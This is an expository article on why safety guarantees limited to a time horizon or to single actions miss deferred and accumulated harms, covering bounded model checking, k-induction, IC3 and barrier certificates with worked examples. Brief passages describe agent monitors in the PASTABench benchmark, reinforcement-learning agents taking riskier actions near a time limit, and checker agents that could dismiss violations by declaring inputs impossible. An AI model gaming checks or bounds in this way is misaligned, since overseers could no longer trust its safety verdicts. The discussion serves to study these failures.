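# Safety guarantees limited in time or to single actions, and the harms they miss

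## What a safety guarantee says, and for how long

A safety guarantee is a statement that a system will avoid some defined harm, backed by a proof, a calculation or a body of tests. Engineers give such guarantees for bridges and aircraft controllers, drug makers give them for medicines, and some researchers want to give them for artificial intelligence. Every guarantee has a scope: it covers a certain period and applies either to single actions or to whole courses of action. A guarantee can be true within its scope and the system can still cause harm, either after the covered period or through the combined effect of actions that were each acceptable.

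### States, actions and traces

The terms used here come mostly from computer science. A *state* is a description of the system and its surroundings at one moment, and an *action* is whatever the system does that leads from one state to the next. A *trace* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The *horizon* is the number of steps, or length of time, that a check, plan or test covers.

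Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave a formal definition of a safety property. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that halts just repeats its last state for ever) and a property as a set of such sequences, namely the ones that comply. Informally, a safety property forbids some "bad thing", such as two processes using the same resource at once. Formally, *P* is a safety property if every execution σ outside *P* has gone irretrievably wrong by some identifiable step *i*:

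$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \ge 0 \;\; \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i \beta \notin P$$

Here σᵢ stands for the first *i* states of the execution and β for any infinite continuation. Once those *i* states have happened, nothing that follows can repair the damage. By contrast, Alpern and Schneider class a requirement like "every request eventually gets an answer" as a liveness property. No finite wait can refute it, since the answer may still come.

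The definition requires that step *i* exist but sets no upper limit on it, so a violation may appear at step 3 or at step three billion. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) studies what an observer can conclude from the beginning of an infinite trace. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation complies, "false" if none does, and open otherwise. For the property "the bad state is never reached", the observer can answer "false" as soon as the bad state appears. Until then the verdict stays open, even after ten thousand steps without a violation. To answer "true", the observer must know which continuations the system can actually produce, which requires a model of the system.

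### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) built a general framework for this kind of model-based guarantee. They think it will be hard to support guarantees over long horizons with tests alone, because conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while the roads stay as they were during the test. Human drivers who get used to such cars may start to drive more aggressively around them, and then the figure no longer holds.

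Their alternative has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the world responds to what the AI system does. It takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next; using a set leaves room for cases where nobody can defend a single number. The *specification* describes which effects are acceptable. It assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a world model with a policy, a policy being the rule by which the system picks its next action from what it has seen and done so far. The *verifier* is the procedure that computes or bounds that value. A system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in a range fixed beforehand as permissible. The result may be an outright proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure, and it always holds relative to the world model. (Dalrymple and colleagues use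 "safety" more loosely than Alpern and Schneider do, for whatever requirements of correct behaviour matter most.)

Under their definition, the world model should cover "all potential future effects" of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of including too many where feasible. This requirement doesn't rule out late harms, because the specification determines which effects are relevant. Suppose the specification for a drug-dosing system requires only that the patient be well on day 14. Then nothing that happens on day 18 is relevant, and a world model that stops at day 14 fully meets the requirement. If the specification requires only that each dose be below some maximum, the world model doesn't need to include the patient at all.

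One reason to limit a specification to a short period is that strong guarantees are often possible only over short periods. Critics of the framework can object that the world is too chaotic to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, which a model merely makes explicit. That seems right, but uncertainty usually grows the further ahead a model predicts. A model that represents this uncertainty accurately may support a strong guarantee for next week and a nearly worthless one for ten years from now. Even a small chance of model error at each step weakens the guarantee as the steps add up.

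The framework has found backers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme built on the idea. In May 2026, the programme's director, Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* that it had moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for formal modelling and proof, and that it now regarded timely international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI as less likely. Ammann also expects that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit with care. Those audits should include the time horizon, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof about fourteen days even if fourteen days is the wrong horizon.

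### Three forms of guarantee

Write a trace as s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂ and so on, with states *s* and actions *a*, and let *B* be the set of harmful states. Guarantees then come in three forms, each of which has to hold on every trace that the system can produce:

- Every action passes a check: for every *t*, a rule that looks at the action aₜ (and perhaps at the state before it) allows it. This is a *per-action check*.
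- No violation occurs within *H* steps: sₜ is outside *B* for every *t* up to *H*. This is a *bounded guarantee*.
- No violation ever occurs: sₜ is outside *B* for every *t*, however long the system runs. This is an *unbounded guarantee*.

Probabilistic versions replace "no violation" with a cap on the chance of one. An unbounded guarantee implies the bounded guarantee for every *H*. But neither a per-action check nor a bounded guarantee implies the unbounded guarantee, and the two together don't either. One counterexample is enough to show this.

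### Ten milligrams a day

A dosing system gives a patient 10 mg of a drug once a day, which is within the limit for a single dose. Each day the body clears 5% of the drug it holds. Harm begins when the amount in the body exceeds 120 mg.

The day after a dose, 9.5 mg of it remains, then about 9.03 mg, and so on. As *Upholding or Breaking the Law of Superposition in Pharmacokinetics* sets out for repeated dosing in general, such remainders form a geometric series, provided that the body clears a fixed fraction of the drug and not a fixed amount. Straight after the *n*th dose the load in milligrams is therefore

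$$L_n = 10\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{\,n-1}) = 200\,(1 - 0.95^n)$$

This gives about 60 mg after a week and 102 mg after two, so a 14-day check passes with what looks like a decent margin. The load reaches 116 mg on day 17 and exceeds the 120 mg limit on day 18, at 120.6 mg. For two days it still falls below the limit before the next dose. From the twentieth dose on, it stays above the limit and climbs towards 200 mg.

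So the per-action check passes every day indefinitely and the 14-day guarantee is true, but the patient still comes to harm. This happens even though the world model is exact, the verifier's arithmetic is right, and the specification puts the danger line in the right place.

A pharmacologist would have doubted that a 14-day check was long enough. *Oral delivery of peptides and proteins* gives the standard accumulation factor for repeated doses as 1/(1 − e^(−kτ)), where *k* is the rate of elimination and τ is the interval between doses. With 5% cleared per interval, the factor is 1/0.05, or 20, so the load levels off at twenty times a single dose. This takes roughly four to five half-lives, or around two months here, because the half-life is about 13.5 days. The 14-day check covers only about one half-life.

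An 18-day check would be long enough to catch the crossing for this patient. But if the daily dose were reduced to 6.01 mg, the crossing wouldn't happen until day 125, and at 6 mg it would never happen. Both of these schedules would pass a 100-day check, so the check wouldn't show which one leads to a crossing.

A per-action check can sometimes secure the long run. For example, capping the daily dose at 6 mg keeps the load from ever exceeding 120 mg. But choosing that cap required calculating the long-run load, and the result is only as accurate as the clearance rate used. In a patient who clears 4% a day, the load from the same daily dose levels off at 150 mg. A rule could also check the current load and block any dose that would take it past 120 mg. This would enforce an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. Alternatively, a cumulative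 budget could limit the total given over a period. Each of these protections relies on information beyond the size of a single dose.

### Deferred harm and accumulated harm

The dosing example combines two problems that can also occur separately. *Deferred harm* is caused within the horizon but appears after it ends. *Accumulated harm* is produced by many actions together, even though each passes its own check. Whether harm is deferred depends on where the horizon ends, and whether it is accumulated depends on the unit being checked.

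On day 18 the first fourteen doses still account for about 83 mg of the load, and the four doses since then account for the other 37 mg. No single dose does the damage, so the harm is accumulated. It is also deferred relative to the 14-day check, in the sense that the schedule the check approved leads to it. The injury was still avoidable on day 14, because the load would have drained away harmlessly if dosing had stopped then. If the check covered 30 days, the harm would no longer be deferred, but it would still be accumulated, and a rule about single doses would still miss it.

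Evaluators of AI agents have run into the same problem. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for these agents, responds to two faults in earlier evaluations. Evaluations that judge each step in isolation miss risk that accumulates, and those that judge the whole trajectory usually do so after it is over, when nobody can step in. The benchmark marks two points in each trajectory, the earliest turn at which a sign of risk is visible and the turn at which continuing would lead to irreversible harm. A good monitor stops the agent between them. The dosing case is easy by that standard, because the load has nearly doubled by day 2 and the dose to refuse is the eighteenth.

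### Why harm comes late

Sometimes a harm falls outside the period a guarantee covers because nobody checked a longer one. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time. The computer counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and lost a little precision when it converted that count for use in its 24-bit registers. The error grew in proportion to running time. After one hour it was 0.0034 seconds, enough to shift the patch of sky in which the radar looked for its target by about 7 metres. The shift was 55 metres after 8 hours and 137 metres after about 20 hours, by which point the target lay outside the patch. The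 battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, and the shift was close to 690 metres.

The Patriot's designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours at one location, and it was accurate enough for that long. Two weeks before the Dhahran strike, the project office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after 8 hours. The system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50%, which at the same rate would take 20 hours. According to GAO, army officials did not calculate this because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the strike. Switching the system off and on again would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

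In other cases the objective itself rewards delay. An optimiser that counts costs and benefits only up to a fixed end will favour pushing a cost past that end if doing so frees something before it. For example, in *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight* (2025), the planner in a model of a power system would empty the long-duration storage by the final period unless the modellers added a rule against it, since leftover energy is worth nothing in the objective. Modellers call such distortions end effects. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) raises the possibility that a software agent that learns from reward could learn to take riskier actions as its time limit approaches, because nothing after the limit counts. According to *Optimising for the long game* (2025), a longer horizon makes early decisions less distorted, but choices still grow more short-sighted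 towards its end.

Sometimes a person delays the harm on purpose. David Tinley, a contract employee who designed programs for Siemens in Pennsylvania, planted code in them from about 2014 to 2016 that made them malfunction after a certain date. Siemens did not know the cause and needed Tinley to fix them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019). Tinley received a six-month prison sentence. The harm did not have to accumulate, because a single insertion was enough to cause it. A test that ran the program normally before the date would have shown nothing wrong, and a saboteur who knows how long the tests last can choose a later date. Testers who suspect sabotage of this kind do better to read the code or set the clock forward than to run the program for another month.

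## Checks that stop after a fixed number of steps

The 14-day check on the drug schedule had to cover only one trace, because the schedule fixed every dose in advance. Programs and circuits respond to inputs, so the number of possible traces multiplies with every step, and there are soon too many to run individually. *Bounded model checking* examines all of them together, up to a chosen number of steps *k*. It produces either a bounded guarantee with horizon *k* or a trace in which something goes wrong.

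### Turning *k* steps into one formula

Biere and others proposed bounded model checking in 1999, and chip makers soon took it up. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003) explain the method in *Bounded Model Checking*. The engineer first describes the system in logic. A state is a list of variables, each true or false. The condition *I*(s) holds when s is an allowed starting state, *T*(s, s′) holds when the system can go from s to s′ in one step, and *B*(s) holds when s is harmful. The checking tool then *unrolls* the system by writing out the transition condition *k* times, with a fresh copy of the state variables for each step, and joining the pieces into one formula.

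$$I(s_0) \wedge T(s_0,s_1) \wedge \dots \wedge T(s_{k-1},s_k) \wedge \big(B(s_0) \vee B(s_1) \vee \dots \vee B(s_k)\big)$$

In this formula, ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". It describes a sequence that begins in a start state, follows *k* valid transitions, and includes at least one harmful state. The tool passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false values that make it true. Any solution gives a trace, state by state, from the start to the violation.

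Biere and colleagues use the example of two processes that share a resource, such as a printer. The state has one bit per process, which is 1 while that process is using the resource. From 00, either process may start using the resource, giving 10 or 01, and from there the system returns to 00. The harmful state is 11. If a programming error also allows the step from 10 to 11, the formula for *k* = 1 still has no solution, because one step from 00 leads only to 10 or 01. With *k* = 2, the solver finds the path 00, 10, 11. The result for *k* = 1 was correct even though the program already contained the error.

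If the solver finds no solution, no trace of the model reaches a harmful state within *k* steps, whatever the inputs. A test run establishes far less, because it follows only one set of inputs. But the check doesn't rule out a harmful state at step *k* + 1, so engineers usually start at *k* = 0 and raise the bound until they find an error, the solver runs out of time or memory, or they reach a bound they know is high enough.

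Working upwards like this means that the first violation the solver finds is the shortest, which makes it easier to debug. Speed was the other attraction. The established method at the time stored the whole set of reachable states in a compressed form, which could exhaust a computer's memory. A SAT solver doesn't need to store the set. In 2003 Biere and colleagues reported that bounded checking usually outperformed the older method as long as *k* stayed below about 60 to 80 clock cycles, and that most of the relevant companies had adopted it within three years. They also acknowledged that in most realistic cases it could not prove the absence of errors. Its users mostly wanted to find errors, and a short horizon is often enough to do that.

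### How many steps would be enough

A system with finitely many states eventually runs out of new ones to reach, so a check with a high enough bound will find a violation if one exists. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, define a *completeness threshold* as any number *CT* such that, if no violation occurs within *CT* steps, none ever occurs.

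The smallest such number is 0 if the system is safe and the length of the shortest violation if it is unsafe. An engineer who knew this number would already know whether the system was safe, so it is no use for checking. Clarke and colleagues therefore look for a larger number that depends only on the network of states and transitions, not on which states are harmful.

One candidate is the *diameter*, the length of the longest shortest path between any two reachable states. For a property like "the harmful state is never reached", only paths from a starting state matter, so the longest shortest path is taken over those alone. This *initialised diameter* is a completeness threshold because if the system can reach a harmful state, it can do so within that many steps.

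The diameter is hard to compute for realistic designs. The solver would have to show that every long path has a shorter one to the same state, which is a harder kind of problem than finding one solution. The *recurrence diameter*, the length of the longest path that never visits the same state twice, is easier to express as a SAT problem. It is a safe substitute because a shortest path never repeats a state, so the recurrence diameter is never smaller than the diameter, though it may be much larger.

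A three-bit counter shows how far the recurrence diameter can exceed the initialised diameter. The counter starts at 0, counts up to 7 and returns to 0. Getting from 0 to 7 takes seven steps, and the longest path without a repeated value also has seven steps, so both diameters are 7. A six-step check would miss a fault that occurs at 7, but a seven-step check covers every value. If the counter also has a "load" input that can set it to any value at once, every value is one step from the start, and the initialised diameter falls to 1. The recurrence diameter stays at 7 because the counter can still go through all its values in turn.

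| Counter | Initialised diameter | Recurrence diameter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 7 | 7 |
| 3 bits, with load input | 1 | 7 |
| 31 bits | 2,147,483,647 | 2,147,483,647 |
| 31 bits, with load input | 1 | 2,147,483,647 |

Each extra bit roughly doubles the length of the count but adds very little to the circuit. According to Clarke and colleagues, counters are the main reason why hardware has such enormously long paths without repeats. Designs without them can be quite manageable: in one set of circuit components that they cite, about a quarter had a diameter below 20. For those components, a bounded check of ordinary length proves safety for good. (For programs with unlimited memory, no general procedure can compute a threshold.)

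### The cost of reaching the threshold

Clarke and colleagues also worked out a threshold for general temporal properties, including liveness properties such as "every request eventually gets an answer". A violation of a liveness property is an infinite trace, but in a finite system it can take the form of a path into a loop in which the answer never comes. They combine the system with an automaton, an abstract machine that accepts exactly the traces that violate the property. In the combined system, a violation is a path from the start into a loop that passes through one of the automaton's accepting states.

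Write d for the diameter of this combined system, rd for its recurrence diameter, and a subscript *I* for paths that begin at a starting state. The threshold is

$$CT = \min\,(rd_I + 1,\; d_I + d)$$

The first term works because a path that has used all its steps without repeating a state must return to a state it has already visited on the next step. The second term allows enough steps to reach an accepting state and then return to it.

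Checking that many steps can take a great deal of computation. Suppose the combined system has ten true/false variables, and so up to 1,024 states. The threshold may then be around a thousand steps. Unrolling the system a thousand times gives a formula with some 10,000 variables, and in the worst case a solver's work grows exponentially with that number, towards 2^10,000 combinations. Clarke and colleagues prove that standard SAT-based bounded checking is *doubly exponential* in the number of state variables, because the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Other methods of checking the same properties are only singly exponential in the number of state variables.

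They trace the gap to the solver keeping no record of the states it has visited. In a chain of *n* diamonds, for example, the system can go left or right around each diamond before the two routes meet again. A search that records the states it has visited goes through each one once or twice, whereas a solver may in the worst case consider all 2ⁿ routes. Clarke and colleagues tried adding such a record to the solver. This removed one of the exponentials, but the modified solver was slower in practice because it could no longer choose freely where to search next, which is what makes SAT solvers fast.

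The size of the formula depends on the bound, and a shallow error needs only a small bound, so worst-case results are a poor guide to whether a bounded check will find a given error. They matter much more to someone who wants to turn the bounded guarantee into an unbounded one just by raising *k*.

### The Boeing 787 and its 248 days

In 2015 Boeing told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a software fault in the 787's generator control units. According to the FAA's order, which appeared in the Federal Register and took effect on 1 May that year, a counter in each unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then goes into a failsafe mode. If the four main units had started up together, all four would do this at the same moment, whatever the phase of flight. The aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, which the FAA considered capable of causing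 loss of control. Having four units protects against separate breakdowns but not against this fault when the units start together.

The figure of 248 days suggests how the counter worked. A signed 32-bit integer, a very common way to store a number, overflows at 2³¹. If the counter counted hundredths of a second, that point comes after

$$\frac{2^{31}}{100 \times 86{,}400} = 248.55 \text{ days}$$

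The match is close, but it is still an inference because neither this order nor its 2018 successor gives the counter's width or unit of time.

If the inference is right, unrolling from power-up at one step per count would take over two billion steps to reach the fault. A check of 80 steps would cover 0.8 seconds. An engineer who suspected the counter could start the check with it almost full, a few steps before the overflow. Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing.

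Until new software was ready, the FAA ordered operators to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days. The job took about an hour and cost an estimated $85 per aircraft, and 28 aircraft on the US register needed it. The control units were still guaranteed to work for only 248 days at a time, but the order kept every run within that limit. The interval also left room for a mistake, since an operator who missed one switch-off and made the next on time would reach only 240 days.

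This remedy works only if the restart resets whatever was building up. Switching off the power clears a counter in working memory, but it doesn't repair a worn bearing or empty a disk that is filling with log files. In those cases the run continues through the restart, so the engineer has to count its length from the last repair or disk cleanup.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required a lasting repair. It gave operators 12 months to install new software in all six generator control units on each aircraft, at an estimated labour cost of $425 per aircraft. By then, 55 aircraft on the US register were affected. The 120-day rule stayed in force for each aircraft until the installation was complete.

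### Bounds in use on software

In software, the bound usually limits the number of passes through each loop. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues collected 2,005 such checks from 24 open-source C and Rust projects in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026). People apparently wrote most of the checks. Explicit loop bounds appeared in 54% of the checks. The largest bound in a check was typically 2, and the highest in the collection was 1,515. The median check took 0.62 seconds.

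A bound of 2 may be enough to cover a loop completely. Bounded checkers can test this by adding an *unwinding assertion*, which checks that the loop has finished by the last permitted pass. If the loop can continue, the tool reports that the bound is too small. Otherwise, the check has covered the entire loop, much as a check up to the completeness threshold would. All 24 projects used these assertions, and Kolyakov and colleagues found only two checks that failed solely because of them.

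But the engineer also chooses the inputs. If a check assumes that a message is at most two bytes long, two passes will be enough for every allowed message and the unwinding assertion will pass, but longer messages will remain unchecked. In the collection, 63% of the checks set some condition on their inputs.

Raising the bound does not fix a mistake in the property being checked. Kolyakov and colleagues found such mistakes in 35 checks, 34 of which still passed. In s2n-tls, an encryption library, one check should have joined two bytes and compared the result with a stored value. Because of C's operator precedence, it compared only the lower byte, and the whole test was true whenever the upper byte was nonzero.

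Published checks of AI-written code use bounds of similar size, sometimes with weaker safeguards. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) checked 8,918 C++ programs, 7,223 of them written by three open-weight language models that are now well behind the best. They allowed ten iterations per loop and 60 seconds per program, with unwinding assertions switched off. Under those settings, the checker drops any execution that needs an eleventh iteration, so a passing result tells us little about a program that works through a list of a thousand numbers. 1,501 programs passed and 2,058 failed. Most of the rest ran out of time or contained code that the tool could not read.

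Mahmud and colleagues also ran many of the programs on test inputs, with tools that catch memory errors and arithmetic errors as they happen. These runs exposed errors in 657 programs, of which the bounded checker had flagged only 120. The checker may never have reached a verdict on some of the other 537, so this is not a clean measure of what a bound of ten misses. The checker also flagged 1,160 programs in which the test runs showed nothing. Disagreement in both directions is roughly what one would expect, because a test follows a few traces to the end, while a bounded check follows a huge number of traces for a short distance.

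AI systems now also operate the checkers. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents work out what each function in a program should do, choose the loop bounds and sort real errors from false alarms, while a conventional bounded checker supplied the verdicts. One benchmark run used a loop bound of 64. The system confirmed 21 bugs in 600 functions of VibeOS, an operating system written largely with AI help, and led to 42 proposed fixes for Linux, of which the maintainers had merged 14 by late November 2026.

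This is an impressive way to find bugs, and the bound hardly matters for that purpose, since a confirmed bug is real at whatever depth it is found. The bound matters more for the system's other verdict, "verified clean", which Sun and colleagues define as holding only within the bound and under the specification that the agents inferred. An agent that picks both therefore also determines how much the verdict guarantees. Sun and colleagues guard against one obvious abuse, in which an agent dismisses a violation by declaring the input that caused it impossible. A solver must first confirm that none of the function's known callers can supply that input. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of another widely used checker, likewise treats a bounded result as a partial guarantee, and reserves claims about all execution lengths for an extension called k-induction.

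### Bounds in use on learned controllers

When a neural network steers a physical system, the short horizon has a different cause. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the tools compute a region containing every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. To guarantee that no state is left out, they make each region slightly too large. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, notes that these errors compound from step to step, which limits such tools to finite horizons. After enough steps, the region is so large that it includes unsafe states even if the real system never goes near them, and the tool can no longer confirm that the system is safe. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a fixed number of time steps in its definition of such a system.

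These checks cover short periods. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of such tools. In one task, a cart on a spring must stay within limits for 20 seconds while the network acts once a second, making 20 decisions. In another, a car with adaptive cruise control travels at about 30 metres per second, some 80 to 100 metres behind another car. The car in front begins to brake, and the tools have to show that the gap stays above a safe distance for the next five seconds, during which the network makes 50 decisions.

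Five seconds is too short for this manoeuvre. Under the equations Sasaki and colleagues give, the car in front slows from about 32 metres per second to about 23 in that time. If it kept braking at the same rate, it would need roughly another eleven seconds to stop, and a tool that had completed the task would have established nothing about those eleven seconds.

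## Proofs that hold for all time

A bounded check takes more work for each step added, but an *inductive invariant* covers every step with a single proof. It is a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves, so it holds after any number of steps.

### Inductive invariants

As before, let *I* describe the starting states, *T* the possible steps and *B* the harmful states. An invariant *Inv* proves a system safe if

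$$I(s) \Rightarrow Inv(s), \qquad Inv(s) \wedge T(s,s') \Rightarrow Inv(s'), \qquad Inv(s) \Rightarrow \neg B(s)$$

The arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

In the dosing example, if the load after one dose is *L* and the daily dose is *d*, the load after the next dose is 0.95*L* + *d*. Take "the load is at most 120 mg" as the condition and 6 mg as the dose. The first dose brings the load to 6 mg, so the condition is true at the start. If the load is at most 120 mg after one dose, then after the next it is at most

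$$0.95 \times 120 + 6 = 120$$

and between doses it only falls. The load therefore never exceeds 120 mg, however long the treatment lasts. The same proof covers a dose that varies from day to day, as long as it never exceeds 6 mg.

With 10 mg a day the sum is 124, so the step fails. The fault in the schedule is that at a load of 120 mg the body clears 6 mg a day while the patient takes 10. The step fails for any load above about 115.8 mg, and the patient passes that level on day 17, the day before the harm. With 6.01 mg a day the sum is 120.01, so one line of arithmetic is enough to flag a schedule that passed a 100-day check.

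A failed step doesn't always mean a fault, because it may start from a state that the system never reaches. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives an example with two numbers, *x* and *y*, that both start at 1. Each step adds 1 to *x* and adds the old *x* to *y*. The value of *y* never drops below 1, but "*y* is at least 1" is not inductive, because a step from *x* = −1 and *y* = 1 gives *y* = 0. The system never reaches *x* = −1, but the condition on *y* doesn't rule it out.

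A state like this is a *counterexample to induction*. We can fix the proof by adding a fact that excludes the state, here "*x* is at least 0". That fact is inductive by itself, and the claim about *y* becomes inductive once we add it. Sometimes neither fact is inductive alone, but the two together are. This happens if each step instead replaces both numbers with their sum. Checking an invariant is usually much easier than thinking of one.

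### Induction over several steps

Suppose a three-bit counter counts from 0 to 5 and then returns to 0, and the value 7 is harmful. The property "the value is not 7" is true because the counter never reaches 6 or 7, but it is not inductive, because a counter that held 6 would go on to 7.

*k-induction* can often prove such a property without an extra fact, by assuming more about the recent past. It has two parts:

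- The base case: the first *k* states of every run are safe. This is a bounded check.
- The step case: any *k* safe states in a row, starting anywhere, lead only to another safe state.

With *k* = 2, the counter passes. Its first two values, 0 and 1, are safe. For it to reach 7 after two safe values, the second would have to be 6, and no value leads to 6.

If the counter also has a "hold" input that leaves its value unchanged, the step case allows the sequence 6, 6, 6, 7, with any number of 6s, so it fails for every *k*. The TU Graz lecture slides *Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* give the standard fix, which is to require that all states in the sequence differ. This doesn't miss any reachable harmful state, because a system that can reach one can do so without visiting any state twice. With this requirement, *k* = 2 works again.

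In a finite system, some *k* is then always large enough, because a path without repeated states must end. This *k* can be far smaller than the completeness threshold. For a counter that runs up to two billion and resets correctly, a bounded check needs two billion steps to reach the top value, while ordinary induction needs one. But the required *k* can also be very large. The slides show that if a chain of *n* safe but unreachable states leads to a harmful one, the proof needs *k* = *n* + 1.

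### How IC3 finds an invariant

In March 2010 Bradley published IC3 (also known as *property-directed reachability*), an algorithm that searches for the missing facts automatically. In *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability*, Een, Mishchenko and Brayton found that it seemed stronger than the previous leading method on industrial problems.

IC3 keeps a sequence of sets of states, called *frames*. The first contains the starting states, and frame *i* contains every state that the system can reach within *i* steps, usually along with some that it can't. IC3 describes each frame by a list of simple facts about the bits. It mainly checks whether any state in the last frame can lead to a harmful one in one step.

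When IC3 finds an offending state, it tries to show that the system can't reach that state within the number of steps being checked. It looks for a fact that rules out the state and still holds after any single step from the preceding frame. If an earlier state in that frame can lead to the offending one, IC3 tries to rule out the earlier state first. If the chain of earlier states goes back to a starting state, the violation is real and the chain is its trace.

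If no state in the last frame can reach harm in one step, IC3 opens a new frame and copies forward every fact that still holds one step later. Once two neighbouring frames are identical, no step leads from a state inside the frame to one outside it, so the frame is an inductive invariant.

On the counter, the offending state is 6, or 110 in binary. IC3 tries to exclude more than this one state by dropping bits from its description. Without the last bit, the new fact is "the first two bits are not both 1", which excludes both 6 and 7. From any value between 0 and 5, the counter stays between 0 and 5, so the search is over. Each dropped bit doubles the number of states a fact excludes, which matters a great deal in a circuit with hundreds of bits. How best to drop bits is still a research question, and *Extended CTG Generalization and Dynamic Adjustment of Generalization Strategies in IC3*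 (2025) is one recent attempt to answer it.

IC3 never unrolls the system by more than one step, so it sends the solver many small queries instead of a single huge one. Bradley concedes that bounded checking is often quicker at finding bugs, though in industrial use IC3 has found deep bugs that other formal methods missed.

### Barrier certificates and supermartingales

When positions and speeds vary continuously, the tools in the last section compute a growing region for every step. A *barrier certificate* makes that unnecessary. It is a function *V* that gives each state a number, at most 1 in every starting state and above 1 in every harmful one, such that the system can never cross from the first range into the second. The states where *V* is at most 1 then form an inductive invariant. (Controllers that plan only a few steps ahead use similar sets, called terminal sets, as places for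 their plans to end.)

In a random system the best one can often get is a small probability of crossing. The usual tool is a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected value after the next step is never higher than its value now. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, state the classical inequality for a supermartingale *X* that is never negative:

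$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{k \ge 0} X_k \ge \lambda\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[X_0]}{\lambda}$$

The left side is the probability that *X* ever reaches λ, with no time limit. The inequality holds for the same reason that a gambler who starts with one coin and plays games that are fair or worse has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 coins. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 100 coins would expect to end with more than one coin on average, which such games don't allow.

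Suppose that each day the number of bacteria in a patient halves with probability 2/3 or doubles with probability 1/3. The expected number tomorrow equals the number today, because 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1. So the chance that the number ever reaches 128 times its starting value is at most 1 in 128, however long the infection lasts.

Not every system has such a certificate. If each step carries at least some fixed chance of harm, whatever the state, harm is certain in the long run. A common alternative is to bound the risk over a finite horizon only, letting the expected value of *V* rise by up to *c* at each step. *Quantitative Verification of Constrained Occupation Time for Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2026) lists these *c-martingales* as a standard finite-horizon method. If *V* starts at 1 and harm begins at *V* = λ, the chance of harm within *H* steps is at most (1 + *cH*)/λ. With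 *c* = 0.1 and λ = 1,000, this bound is 1.1% for 100 steps and reaches 100%, which makes it useless, at 9,990 steps.

*On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) shows that the usual c-martingale conditions are stricter than necessary in states that are already unsafe, and that weaker conditions give tighter bounds.

Under certain conditions, a safe system must have a certificate. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that, for continuous-time random systems over a finite horizon, a polynomial certificate exists whenever the system meets its safety requirement with some margin. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves a similar result over unlimited time for systems that move in discrete steps and must reach a target while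 avoiding harm. The polynomial may still be too complicated for any tool to find, so a failed search does not prove that the system is unsafe.

### Certificates learned by neural networks

Many researchers now train a neural network to serve as the certificate. Training does not have to guarantee a valid certificate, because a separate verifier checks the trained network. If the verifier finds states where the network fails, it returns them for further training.

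*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses this loop for controllers that must reach a target without first entering an unsafe region. To prove that a controller succeeds with probability ρ, the certificate must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in the unsafe region, and its expected value must fall at every step until the system reaches the target. The bound has no time limit, but it does not cover what the system does after reaching the target.

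For a success probability of 99.9999%, the certificate function has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting region and the unsafe one. The verifier checks a grid of points and uses a limit on the function's steepness to cover the gaps, so a steep function needs a very fine grid. Badings and colleagues train the logarithm of the certificate instead, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They also calculate tighter limits on steepness. Together these changes let them verify bounds as high as 99.9999%, orders of magnitude beyond earlier work.

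The networks and systems in this field are often tiny. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), the certificate is valid by construction once training converges. Its networks have five to ten neurons per layer, and one benchmark is a four-dimensional linear system. The simplest network verified that system in every configuration but could not verify a benchmark with exponential terms within 10,000 training rounds.

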